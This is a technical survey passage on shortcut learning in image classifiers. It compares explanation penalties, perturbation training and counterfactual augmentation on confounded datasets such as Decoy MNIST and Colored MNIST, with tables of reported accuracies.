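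If counterfactual edits change only part of the core feature, the unchanged part looks like a shortcut. Suppose the core feature has two parts, each equal to $y$, and an example with label 1 is (1, 1, 3), where the last entry is the shortcut. Changing the first part and the label gives (−1, 1, 3) with label −1, which pushes the classifier's weights along (1, −1, −3). The original pushes them along (1, 1, 3), so the sum is (2, 0, 0), and the classifier gives no weight to the second core part or the shortcut. Joshi and He give a condition under which such partial edits are worse than no edits. With equally strong core and shortcut signals and unit variances, the condition holds when the edited part has less than about 77% of the core feature's squared signal.

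They found a similar effect in a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on edits that inserted words scored 55.0% on examples edited by negation, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on the same number of unedited examples. Editing the shortcut instead avoids this problem, because (1, 1, −3) and (1, 1, 3) add up to (2, 2, 0). But the edit then has to change every part of the shortcut.

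### Perturbing the masked positions

A mask can also specify which changes to try during training. Heo and colleagues train the model to stay correct under the worst change to the masked positions:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{ \ell\big(f(x^{(n)};\theta),y^{(n)}\big) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa} \ell\big(f(x^{(n)}+\epsilon\odot m^{(n)};\theta),y^{(n)}\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $m^{(n)}$ is the mask, and $\epsilon \odot m^{(n)}$ multiplies the change $\epsilon$ by the mask elementwise, so only the masked region changes. Each masked position can change by at most $\kappa$. The first loss is the ordinary one, and $\alpha$ weights the loss on the changed input.

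In the two-feature example, the worst change lowers the margin from $w_1 + 3w_2$ to $w_1 + 3w_2 - \kappa|w_2|$. The maximum-margin classifier for these worst cases lies along $(1, 3 - \kappa)$ if $\kappa$ is below 3, and along $(1, 0)$ otherwise. With $\kappa = 1$, the direction is $(1, 2)$ and the classifier gets every flipped example wrong. It gets them right only when $\kappa$ exceeds about 2.67, nearly the full size of the shortcut. The method therefore depends on how far the masked values could plausibly move, and the mask does not contain that information. Ross and colleagues prefer gradients partly for this reason, since methods based on perturbations need rules suited to each kind of data.

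Finding the worst change in a neural network is hard, and Heo and colleagues try three substitutes:

- Random noise on the masked positions, with the loss averaged over several draws.
- Projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the masked values in the direction that raises the loss and brings them back within the limit $\kappa$. It may stop at a change that is not the worst one.
- Interval bound propagation, which computes a range for each class score that covers every allowed change. Training then uses the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for the others. This guards against every allowed change, but Heo and colleagues recommend it only for small networks.

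### Flat at the training points, but not everywhere

The gradient penalty worked in the linear example because a linear score has the same slope everywhere. A network can be flat at every training point and still depend on the shortcut. Let $t$ be the shortcut's value, which is 3 or −3 in training, and consider

$$h(t) = \max(0,\,t+1) - \max(0,\,t-1) - 1.$$

This function is −1 for $t$ below −1, rises between −1 and 1, and is 1 for $t$ above 1. Its sign gives the correct label for every training example, and its slope is zero at both 3 and −3. The gradient penalty is therefore zero, even though the function uses only the shortcut. Perturbation training with $\kappa$ below 2 would also fail to penalize it, because the perturbed inputs stay where the function is flat. Once $\kappa$ is above 3, the worst perturbation reverses the sign of $h$, and the loss on the perturbed input becomes large.

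Heo and colleagues show a milder version of this with a small network and two-dimensional data, where only the horizontal coordinate should decide the class. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was vertical near each training point but curved elsewhere. A strong penalty on the model's weights straightened it. Interval bound propagation gave a nearly vertical boundary without the weight penalty.

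Their theorems explain this for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions that researchers update with data. Each input has a length scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change noticeably. The expected value of one over the squared length scale is $r$, and a small $r$ means very smooth functions. Theorem 1 assumes that the function has zero slope in the shortcut direction at every training point. If the shortcut then moves by $\delta$, the output changes by at least an amount proportional to $r\delta$ times an expression that depends on the input. Keeping this change small requires a small $r$, but the same $r$ applies to the core feature, so the model also becomes less able to respond to that feature. A separate $r$ for each input would solve the problem, but Heo and colleagues point out that neural networks have no such setting.

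The constant in the theorem's lower bound has to depend on the labels, including their sign. In this model, changing the sign of every training label also changes the sign of the function and of its response to the shortcut, so no positive lower bound can hold for both sets of labels. The proof assumes that $\delta$ is much smaller than the distance to any training point, and it treats a matrix that depends on the length scales as fixed while averaging over them. The theorem is best read as an argument about how the change grows with $r$, and it does not guarantee a particular amount of change.

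Theorem 2 bounds the change under perturbation training by $2C\,r\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance in the shortcut direction and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. The important quantity, $C$, measures how far any input can be, in the shortcut direction, from the set of inputs on which training has made the loss small. If training succeeds for every possible shortcut value, $C$ is zero and the function does not need to be smooth. But the theorem does not show how to make $C$ small, so it assumes much of what perturbation training has to achieve. It also leaves out the variation that a small remaining loss would still allow.

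An appendix extends the argument for the gradient penalty to networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit is either active or inactive for a given input, and zero slope in the shortcut direction means that the active units' contributions to it cancel. Changing the shortcut can switch some units on or off and end the cancellation, as happens in $h$ between 3 and −3. Heo and colleagues conclude that the change in output grows with the size of the network's weights, but their last step gives only an upper limit, so large weights allow a large change without guaranteeing one.

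### Many irrelevant positions

Perturbation training becomes less effective when the shortcut covers many positions. Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues considers $D$ irrelevant features that each equal the label $y$ exactly, and one core feature that equals $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. A linear regression predicts $y$, and training adds independent noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best estimate weights each feature by its precision, which is one over its noise variance. Each irrelevant feature has precision 1 and the core feature has precision $K$, so the core feature gets the weight $K/(K+D)$. With $K = 10$, this weight falls from about 0.91 at $D = 1$ to 0.5 at $D = 10$ and about 0.09 at $D = 100$.

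| Irrelevant features | Weight on the core feature | Total weight on the irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The change occurs because averaging a hundred separately perturbed copies of $y$ cancels most of their noise, leaving a noise variance of 1/100, compared with 1/10 for the core feature. The calculation leaves out the loss on the original examples. Including that loss with equal weight would lower the core weight to 0.83 with one irrelevant feature and 0.05 with a hundred.

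The proposition depends on the noise being independent across features. If we add the same random number to all hundred irrelevant features, their mean keeps a variance of 1 and the core weight returns to 0.91. The exact worst-case change doesn't average out either, because it moves every irrelevant feature in the harmful direction at once. Heo and colleagues connect the proposition to methods that search for the worst change by arguing that the search becomes less reliable with many positions.

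The gradient penalty has the same weakness in this setting. *Noise & pattern* (2025) restates a result by Bishop that training on noisy inputs acts like a penalty on squared gradients. The match is exact for linear regression with squared error, where independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ on the masked features and a gradient penalty of strength $\sigma^2$ both add $\sigma^2\sum_d w_d^2$ to the expected loss. Spreading a total weight $W$ evenly over $D$ features reduces the sum to $W^2/D$, so a penalty of strength 1 gives the same weights as in the table. Raising the noise variance or the penalty strength to 100 restores the core weight to 0.91 for a hundred features. Proposition 1 therefore supports strengthening either method as the mask grows, but not choosing gradient penalties over noise.

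### What the mask and the edit have to get right

A mask has to cover the whole shortcut. Suppose the square appears in two corners, so that an example is (1, 3, 3), and the mask marks only one of them. The penalty drives that feature's weight toward zero, but the remaining features are (1, 3), as in the original problem. A mask over the core feature is worse, because it pushes the model further toward the shortcut. Rieger and colleagues compare wrong explanations to wrong class labels, since both produce a wrong model.

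Only some training examples need masks. In Ross and colleagues' experiment on small color images, masks on about 5% of the training set were enough to make a network switch from the corner rule to the top-row rule. When every training batch included masked examples, 50 masks (0.2% of the set) were enough.

Programs can make masks with little effort, but their mistakes can be systematic. To find the colored patches in skin images, Rieger and colleagues divided each image into segments and selected those whose color differed substantially from typical Caucasian skin. In a collection with more varied skin tones, a rule like this might mark darker skin as a patch.

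For a counterfactual example, the edit must change the shortcut and preserve the core feature. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, express this as an equation. Let $h_d$ be the features that should not matter, $h_y$ the features that the label causes, and $g(h_d, h_y)$ the process that produces the image. An edit is valid if

$$\text{edit}\big(g(h_d,h_y)\big) = g\big(h_d',h_y\big),$$

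where $h_d'$ is a new value of the irrelevant features. Repainting the gray square meets this condition, because the result is the same image we would have got by choosing another shade at the start. For most real data, Ilse and colleagues acknowledge, we usually cannot check the condition. An edit might miss part of $h_d$ or damage $h_y$. They argue that it can still help if it weakens the shortcut more than it harms the core feature.

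Many common image edits leave the confounding in place. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* that rotating or scaling an image cannot separate an object's color from its shape. Combining patches from different images doesn't separate them either, since each patch keeps its original pairing of shape and color. They measure confounding as twice the mutual information between two features, which is zero when neither feature helps predict the other. In the two-digit tables from the first section, confounding is 2 bits for the perfect set and about 1.84 for the severe set. Adding one correctly edited copy of every image reduces the perfect set's confounding to zero, while adding a rotated copy of each leaves it at 2 bits.

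The edited image also needs a correct label. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a generator changes an image to alter the classifier's answer, and a "teacher" (a person or a program) judges what changed. If the core feature is intact, the image joins the training set with its original label. Otherwise the method discards it. Without this check, a 3 that the generator had turned into a 7 could enter the training set with the label 3.

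One of the teachers in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) checks each counterfactual image with a mask that is +1 where the core feature lies and −1 elsewhere. It multiplies the size of the change at each pixel by the mask, adds up the results, and keeps or rejects the image based on the sign of the total. This works only if the core feature and the shortcut are in different parts of the image.

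### When the color is on the digit itself

If the digit itself is colored, the same pixels carry its shape and its color. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, use this case to show the limits of feedback about regions. Their network misclassified a 0 as a 9 because the 0 had the color of the 9s in training. A map of the important pixels highlighted the digit, which was the correct region, but did not show that the network was relying on its color.

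A region mask cannot correct this. Suppose every stroke pixel is pure red or pure green, with red and green values of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and every background pixel is (0, 0). Masking the strokes discourages the network from using the shape, and masking the background leaves the color of the strokes available. Masking only the red values hides the red digits but not the green ones, so the network can still tell the colors apart but can no longer read half of the digits.

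Shape depends on the sum of the red and green values and color on their difference, but a mask can only select the values one at a time. "Ignore color" means the output should not change when red goes up and green goes down by the same amount. We could write this as a penalty on $(\partial f/\partial \text{red} - \partial f/\partial \text{green})^2$ at each pixel, but this penalizes a direction instead of a region, and someone has to know the direction.

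Stammer and colleagues tested region masks on computer-generated scenes. Every scene in one class contained a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube was always gray in training but could be any color at test time. Masks that directed the network to the relevant objects raised its test accuracy over all classes only from 70.3% to 70.8%. They then used a model that first converts each scene into a table of objects with their shapes, sizes and colors. Because the table lists color separately, they could easily state a single rule that gray should never matter. This rule raised accuracy on the affected class from 53.0% to 83.5%, though results varied widely between runs.

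*From Hope to Safety* (2023) finds a direction in a hidden layer that represents the unwanted concept and penalizes the model's sensitivity along it. Perfect confounding could also interfere with finding this direction. In the two-feature example, the direction from the examples with one shortcut value to those with the other is (1, 3). Penalizing sensitivity along (1, 3) would penalize $w_1 + 3w_2$, which is the margin on the training data. To isolate the shortcut, we would need examples in which it varies separately from the label.

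Rieger and colleagues require individual pixels to have no importance, so that only combinations of pixels can affect the prediction. A single stroke pixel reveals the color but very little of the shape, so this requirement removes the most direct way to use color. The model can still use color, however, because a combination of two red pixels also reveals that the digit is red.

A counterfactual example can show directly that color should not determine the label. A 3 repainted in the color of the 7s supplies a combination of digit and color missing from the training data, even though no region of the image contains the color alone. A short program can do the repainting when each digit has a single flat color. A generator that learns to edit from perfectly confounded images has to separate color from shape without any example of the two varying independently.

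## Experiments with decoy digits

The digits with gray squares from the first section come from Decoy MNIST, a benchmark named after MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues gave the 4×4 square in each training image the shade 255 − 25*y*, where *y* is the digit, so the shades run from white (255) for a 0 to dark gray (30) for a 9. In the test images, the shades are random.

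The network had two hidden layers, with 50 and 30 units. After training on plain digits, it labeled 96% of the test digits correctly. After ordinary training on the digits with squares, it labeled 99.6% of its training images correctly, compared with 98% for plain digits, but only 55% of the test images. In one case it labeled a 7 as a 3, and a map of its input gradients suggested that the square caused the error. When the researchers masked the square in every training image and added the gradient penalty, test accuracy returned to the level for plain digits.

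The untreated network did not rely on shade alone. If the test shades are drawn evenly from the ten training shades, one image in ten has the shade paired with its digit in training, so a network that used only shade would score about 10%. If the untreated network classified all of those images correctly, its 55% accuracy means it also classified half of the others correctly (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55).

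### Six methods on the same squares

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods that use masks. They put a square in each of the 60,000 training images and set its shade according to the digit, so their training data were perfectly confounded too. They also added squares to Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of ten kinds of clothing. Their network was convolutional, which means that its first layers slide the same small filters over the whole image. The six methods were:

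- The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.
- A penalty on Grad-CAM maps, which use a network's last convolutional layer to show, at low resolution, which regions support its answer.
- A penalty on input gradients multiplied by influence functions, which estimate how a change to a training image would change the trained model.
- Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), the method of Rieger and colleagues. It splits the network's output into the contribution of the masked region and the contribution of everything else, then penalizes the masked region's share.
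- HINT, which rewards the network when its Grad-CAM map highlights the object. Its masks mark the digit or garment instead of the square.
- Edited copies. For each masked image, the training set gains a copy with the same label and random values in the masked pixels.

A program makes the edited copies from the masks, so they are counterfactual examples, though Friedrich and colleagues call them "counterexamples". The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in digit accuracy when the masks cover only half of the right region or an unrelated region.

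| Method | Digits | Clothing | Half masks | Unrelated masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.9 | 58.3 | – | – |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | +9.5 | −4.2 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | +17.2 | −22.1 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | +17.9 | +17.8 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | +17.7 | +4.1 |
| Edited copies | 98.9 | 87.7 | +6.7 | +0.3 |
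| Ordinary training, no squares | 98.8 | 89.1 | – | – |

With full masks, the gradient penalty and the edited copies do almost equally well on the digits. Both match a network trained without the squares, and the 0.1-point gap between them is no larger than the variation between runs. The clothing images are harder, and the differences are larger. The gradient penalty again matches the network trained without squares, and the edited copies come within 1.4 points of it. HINT does no better than ordinary training, perhaps because a network can give weight to the garment and still use the square. Small advantages for the penalties mean little, though, because Friedrich and colleagues chose the penalty strengths by test accuracy, and the edited copies have no such setting to tune.

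The edited copies have random pixels in place of the square, so they remove the shade instead of changing it to another digit's. In the linear example, this kind of edit was weaker early in training, but here 50 passes through the data were enough. Training took 178 seconds with the copies, compared with 96 seconds for ordinary training and 492 seconds with the gradient penalty.

Masks can also correct a network that has already learned the shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way for 50 passes through the training data, then switched on one of the methods. Test accuracy recovered with the gradient penalty, the Grad-CAM penalty, HINT and the edited copies, but not with CDEP or the influence-function penalty. With the gradient penalty, accuracy fell sharply before it recovered, and they think more careful tuning would avoid this drop.

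A clean gradient map is weak evidence that a correction has worked, much weaker than the recovered test accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the square stood out on maps of what influenced the network's output. On gradient maps, this share fell from 23.1% after ordinary training to 0.0% with the gradient penalty. On maps from LIME, which changes patches of an image and fits a simple model to the effect on the output, the share fell only from 59.8% to 32.1%. The gradient penalty shrinks the quantity that a gradient map displays, so the map would look clean even if the network still used the square in ways that gradients at the training images don't capture.

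### How many masks training needs

Drawing a mask for every image takes a lot of work, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the comparison with masks for only a random subset of the 60,000 training images. The gradient penalty needed a few dozen masks to overcome the effect of the squares. Training on edited copies needed considerably more.

A few edited copies, like a few real counterexamples, have little influence on training. Fifty copies would make up less than 0.1% of the training set, and in the two-feature example, one counterexample among a thousand examples barely changed the direction of the first training step. Raising the strength of the gradient penalty can compensate for a small number of masks. Giving the copies extra weight might similarly compensate for their small number, since they fill some of the groups missing from the original data. The comparison does not include this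 combination of counterfactual examples and group reweighting.

The distribution of masks across training batches also matters. With the small color images of Ross and colleagues, switching the model from the corner rule to the top-row rule took about 1,000 masks, or only 50 if every batch included some of them. The training set had roughly 20,000 images and each batch had 256, so with 50 masks scattered at random, about half of the batches would contain none. The penalty is zero in those batches, so nothing opposes the corner rule. With 1,000 masks, a batch contains about 13 on average.

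The switch was gradual, and over a wide range of penalty strengths and mask counts the network responded to both the corners and the top row. A network trained with too few masks can therefore use a mixture of the two rules, which would not show up in tests on images from the training source.

Masks can also reduce the number of labeled examples that training needs, depending on which rule they leave the network to learn. When the masks covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Masks over the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn. With four colors, the corners can all match in 4 ways, but the three top pixels can all differ in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. A mask over an easy shortcut may leave the network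 with a core feature that takes more data to learn.

### Incomplete and misplaced masks

Masks from people or programs will sometimes miss part of the shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues simulated this with masks that covered only half of each square. The gradient penalty still raised digit accuracy by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 with full masks. The edited copies raised it by 6.7 points, compared with 20.0 with full masks. The gap between the two methods was wider on clothing, where the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 24.2 points and the copies raised it by 3.4.

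The result for the copies is what theory would predict. Half of the square remains visible in every copy, and the training set still contains all the original images, so a network can still predict the label from the unmasked part of the square.

The gradient penalty did better than the linear example suggests. In that example, penalizing one part of the shortcut leaves the classifier free to use the rest. The network's design is a likely reason for the difference. Each first-layer filter covers 5×5 pixels, more than the whole square, so many of the units that respond to the masked half also take input from the other half. Reducing their response to one half can weaken their response to the other. This does not happen in a linear classifier, which has a separate weight for every pixel. Friedrich and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, half masks would help less in a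 fully connected network like the one Ross and colleagues used.

This kind of explanation does not account for HINT's result on clothing, where it gained nothing with correct masks but 21 points with incomplete ones. Less information should not help, so the outcome probably depends on something other than the masks, such as the strength of the reward.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried masks that marked a 5×3 rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom rows, away from both the digit and the corners. These masks give no useful information about the shortcut, so a method that relies on the information in its masks should gain nothing from them. The gradient penalty gained 3.3 points and the edited copies gained 0.3, both less than the standard deviation between runs.

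CDEP failed this check. It gained 17.8 points with the unrelated masks, almost as much as the 18.2 points it gained with the correct ones. With empty masks it gained 3.5 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5. CDEP therefore seems to need some masked region but to benefit little from the correct one. Friedrich and colleagues leave the cause open and question the method's reliability. Without the check, 97.1% accuracy on digits would have looked like good evidence that CDEP used the information in the masks.

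The influence-function penalty had the highest digit accuracy of any method when the masks were correct, but with unrelated masks it lost 22.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 39.6. Friedrich and colleagues presume that training collapsed to random guessing.

### When half of the image is a decoy

Heo and colleagues found that every method did about equally well on the original squares, so they built a harder version. One half of each image shows the digit, and the other half is a decoy whose color reveals the label. Every pixel of the decoy is informative, and the two halves swap places at random. In the validation and test images, the decoy always has the color of a different digit, so a network that used only the decoy would get every test image wrong.

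Heo and colleagues treat the ten digits as the groups, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any single digit. Every test image is a counterexample, so average accuracy also measures how well a network classifies digits despite a misleading decoy. The table shows averages over three runs, in percent.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.1 | 10.5 |
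| CDEP | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Random noise in the masked half | 29.5 | 19.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 |
| Worst-case perturbation, by projected gradient descent | 67.6 | 51.4 |
| Worst-case perturbation, by interval bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 |
| Gradient penalty and projected gradient descent | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Gradient penalty and interval bounds | 96.9 | 95.0 |

The poor result for random noise fits Proposition 1 from the previous section, because independent noise on many masked positions averages out. With projected gradient descent, average accuracy is more than twice as high.

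These results do not show whether the gradient penalty or worst-case perturbation is better, because the penalty has higher average accuracy but lower accuracy on the worst digit. The perturbation results also depend on how far each masked pixel may move. Average accuracy was 67.6% with a limit of 3, the setting used in the table. With a limit of 2 it was 74.6%, above the gradient penalty's average, though with a standard deviation of 5.6 points.

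The gain from combining the two is far larger than these uncertainties and does not depend on finely tuned settings. With a perturbation limit of 3, average accuracy was at least 95.6% for penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1.5. The gain does depend on having both parts. Average accuracy fell to 75.5% when Heo and colleagues reduced the penalty strength to 0.0001, and to 59.5% when they restored the penalty and reduced the perturbation limit to 0.0001 instead.

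Perturbation training also improved other penalties. CDEP alone was no better than ordinary training, but CDEP with projected gradient descent reached 84.8% accuracy on average and 64.2% on the worst digit. With a penalty on integrated gradients, another measure of how much each pixel matters, adding perturbation training raised accuracy from 26.7% to 80.5%. Adding a penalty to perturbation training does not always help, however. On a small vision transformer, which relates patches of an image through a mechanism called attention, a penalty on the attention maps reached 19.0%, perturbation training reached 64.6%, and the two together reached 63.1%.

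### Why the combination works

To explain the gain, Heo and colleagues computed the size of the gradient over the decoy half of each training image, and the ratio of that size to the size over the digit half. Both should be close to zero if a network ignores the decoy. The table gives the medians.

| Training method | Gradient over the decoy half | Ratio to the gradient over the digit half |
|---|---|---|
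| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 |
| Interval bounds | 6.7 | 0.05 |

The gradient penalty made the network almost flat over the decoy, but it also flattened the digit half. Dividing the first number by the second gives a rough gradient of only 0.009 over the digit, and the response to the decoy was still about a quarter of that. The same division gives about 134 for the network with interval bounds. Its response to the decoy was only about 5% of its strong response to the digit, but still far from zero.

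The two numbers measure different things. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by 0.001 makes the first number a thousand times smaller but leaves the ratio and the predicted digits unchanged. A network can therefore lower its gradient penalty without becoming less dependent on the decoy relative to the digit. Perturbation training prevents this because the network has to give the right answer with high confidence even after the decoy changes, which requires a strong response to the digit. The penalty then reduces the response to the decoy that remains after perturbation training. Even a small remaining response can matter when the decoy fills half of the image, because changing its color changes all of its pixels at once.

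Heo and colleagues report that both measures were low when they combined interval bounds with the penalty, but they give no figures for that network. They took these measurements only at training images, and the previous section showed that a function can be flat at every training point and still depend on the shortcut elsewhere. The measurements make the explanation plausible, but the drop in accuracy after removing either method is stronger evidence that the two complement each other.

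### An unexpected result for group DRO

In the same experiment, group DRO reached 64.1% average accuracy, 49 points above ordinary training, and 28.1% accuracy on the worst digit. The theory does not predict this gain, because each digit has only one decoy color in training, so the ten groups are the same as the ten classes.

A stronger penalty on the network's weights or a shorter training run could have changed which feature the network learned. But Heo and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight penalty for ordinary training and mention no separate tuning for group DRO. If they used the same settings for both, those settings cannot explain the difference.

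An appendix lists results for the gradient penalty at several strengths. The results at a strength of 10 happen to be identical to those for group DRO. Both methods had an average accuracy of 64.1% and an accuracy of 28.1% on the worst digit, each with a standard deviation of 0.1.

There is another hint in the list, which highlights one setting for the gradient penalty alone and one for worst-case perturbation alone. The highlighted perturbation result matches the one in the main comparison, but the highlighted penalty result, at strength 10, matches group DRO's result instead of the penalty's own main result of 72.5% and 46.2%. Deviations of 0.1 would also make group DRO the most consistent method in the experiment, although its worst-group accuracy varied by 4.6 and 10.7 points in the same researchers' tests on plant and skin images.

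The NeurIPS version by Heo and colleagues contains both sets of figures unchanged. The description of their released code, *robust mlx* (2023), lists five training methods, none of which is group DRO. Their conference slides do not list it either. These lists do not prove that nobody ran group DRO, and a baseline could easily have come from separate code.

A copying error would explain the match, but these documents do not show whether one occurred or which result would be wrong. The match could also be chance, though two experiments are unlikely to agree in all four numbers that way. The entry is therefore poor evidence on whether group DRO helps under perfect confounding. Heo and colleagues also call the comparison unfair to group DRO, because masks give the other methods more information than group labels provide. A new run with the same data and several random seeds would resolve the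 question.

### Why ordinary training scores anywhere from 15% to 79%

All these training sets are perfectly confounded, yet test accuracy after ordinary training ranges from 15.1% to 78.9%. Part of the difference comes from the test images. A random shade matches the label in about one image in ten, while the decoys of Heo and colleagues never do. To correct for this, the last column below gives estimated accuracy on only the test images with a misleading decoy, assuming that a network is always right when the decoy matches.

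| Experiment | Decoy's share of the image | Network | Test accuracy | Estimate with a misleading decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich and colleagues, digits | 2% | Convolutional | 78.9% | 77% |
| Friedrich and colleagues, clothing | 2% | Convolutional | 58.3% | 54% |
| Ross and colleagues, digits | 2% | Fully connected | 55% | 50% |
| Heo and colleagues, digits | 50% | Fully connected | 15.1% | 15% |

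Most of the range remains after the correction. Heo and colleagues attribute their low figure mainly to how much of the image the decoy fills, and the linear example supports this. Suppose the shortcut covers *D* pixels, each with the value *ay*, where *y* is the label (+1 or −1) and *a* is a constant. Training gives each pixel a weight proportional to *a*, so together the pixels add an amount proportional to *Da*² to the margin. A single shortcut feature of strength *a*√*D* would have the same effect. Half of a 28×28 image is 392 pixels and the square is 16, so at the same pixel values the larger decoy is √(392/16) ≈ 5 times as strong. In the linear example, a misleading shortcut produces a wrong answer once it is stronger than the core feature, so a color that does little harm in a corner can decide the answer when it fills half of the image.

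Ross and colleagues suggest that their untreated network did better than guessing partly because the shade rule is not very simple and the digits are not very complex. Neighboring shades differ by 25 on a scale of 255, so a network that relied on the square alone would have to distinguish ten fairly similar grays, and recognizing a 0 or a 1 from its strokes may be easier.

In experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, the squares lowered accuracy more when the core feature was harder to learn. With the same squares and the same kind of network, accuracy fell by 19.9 points on digits, from 98.8% to 78.9%, and by 30.8 points on clothing, from 89.1% to 58.3%. Shah and colleagues and Nam and colleagues also found that networks relied more on a shortcut when it was easier to learn than the core feature.

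The type of network probably matters too. With squares of the same size, the convolutional network was more accurate than the fully connected one, both on plain digits (98.8% versus 96%) and on digits with misleading squares. But the two experiments also differed in network size and training, so they do not isolate the effect of convolution. In Heo and colleagues' version, the vision transformer scored only 10.0% after ordinary training.

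Accuracies from different versions are not comparable on their own because the baselines differ so much. An accuracy of 70% would be a large improvement over ordinary training on the half-image decoys, but on Friedrich and colleagues' digits it would be worse than training without masks.

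## Experiments with colored digits

Coloring the strokes puts the color in the same pixels as the digit's shape, whereas a gray square in the corner leaves the digit unchanged. Color is also a stronger shortcut than the square, because a network can detect it from any stroke pixel and ten bright colors are easier to tell apart than ten shades of gray.

### Versions of the dataset

Several datasets are called Colored MNIST. The best-known one, from the work on invariant risk minimization (IRM), is not perfectly confounded. Ilse and colleagues rebuilt it for their experiments. They put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, then reversed the labels of a quarter of the images. They colored one class red and the other green, then swapped the color of 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test set.

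All four combinations of label and color occur in training. Color gives the right label for 80% or 90% of the training images, while shape gives it for 75% because some labels were reversed. Relying on color therefore gives higher training accuracy, and ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% on the test images. A method that does well on this dataset may still fail when two of the four combinations are missing from training.

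The other versions discussed here have ten classes, one per digit. They come from *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Jung, Shim and colleagues, 2023), *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021), *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (Mao, Cha and colleagues, 2020), and *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). The 2023 paper by Reddy and colleagues uses the same recipes as the 2022 one.

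| Version | What is colored | Colors per digit | Color matches the digit in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Strokes | One | 95% to 100% |
| Sauer and Geiger, single | Strokes | One, with slight variation | 100% |
| Sauer and Geiger, double | Strokes and background | One for each part | 100% |
| Mao and colleagues | Background | Two | Apparently 100% |
| Reddy and colleagues, 2022 and 2023 | Strokes, or strokes and background | One for each part | 95% |

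The table says "apparently" for Mao and colleagues because they mention no exceptions to their color scheme. In both papers by Reddy and colleagues, stroke thickness is a further shortcut. The training digits 0 to 4 always have thin strokes and 5 to 9 always have thick ones, so thickness perfectly separates the two groups. Test digits can have either thickness.

### Removing the last counterexamples

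Jung and colleagues trained classifiers on digits with 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.5% counterexamples. They then deleted the counterexamples from the 0.5% set, which left a perfectly confounded set. The comparison between these two sets is unusually clean because they differ by only one image in 200.

Jung and colleagues compared ordinary training with their own method, CDvG, and several other methods for removing shortcuts. ReBias uses a helper network designed to pick up the shortcut, and trains the classifier to learn something different. Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, gives more weight to images that are hard for a shortcut-prone network. DisEnt builds on Learning from Failure by swapping shortcut features between images inside the network. BPA sorts the training images into clusters and reweights them. CDvG adds generated recolorings of the training digits. The table gives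 test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Counterexamples in training | Ordinary training | ReBias | Learning from Failure | DisEnt | BPA | Generated recolorings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 96.2 |
| 0.5% | 39.1 | 70.5 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
| 1% | 56.0 | 87.4 | 79.8 | 75.5 | 72.6 | 96.1 |
| 2% | 69.3 | 92.9 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 78.5 | 96.9 |
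| 5% | 83.9 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 85.0 | 85.3 | 96.7 |

When the training data contains no counterexamples, ordinary training does little better than a rule that uses only color. Its accuracy on digits with misleading colors is about 3%, after the same correction for chance matches as with the decoy digits. The networks trained on digits with small gray squares reached 50% and 77%.

Raising the share of counterexamples from 0% to 0.5% improves ordinary training by 27 points, Learning from Failure by 53 and ReBias by 56. The reweighting in Learning from Failure therefore gives it a 27-point advantage over ordinary training at 0.5%, but an advantage of less than one point at 0%, which is within the variation between runs. Theory predicts this for a method that can only reweight existing images. At 5% the advantage disappears, because ordinary training has enough counterexamples to do as well.

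ReBias fails at 0% even though its helper network contains information about the kind of shortcut to avoid. This is probably because color and digit always agree, so an accurate classifier's predictions cannot be statistically independent of color, whether it uses the color or the digit.

One other method, SoftCon, did better than these, reaching 34.1% at 0%. It pulls together images of the same class that have different shortcut values. Jung and colleagues say it breaks down because it needs such pairs and this dataset has none, but they do not explain why it still did almost three times as well as ordinary training.

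The recolorings keep accuracy between 95.7% and 96.9% at every level. They raise accuracy by 84 points at the 0% level and by 13 points at the 5% level, where ReBias does equally well without them. Combining them with Learning from Failure adds at most half a point.

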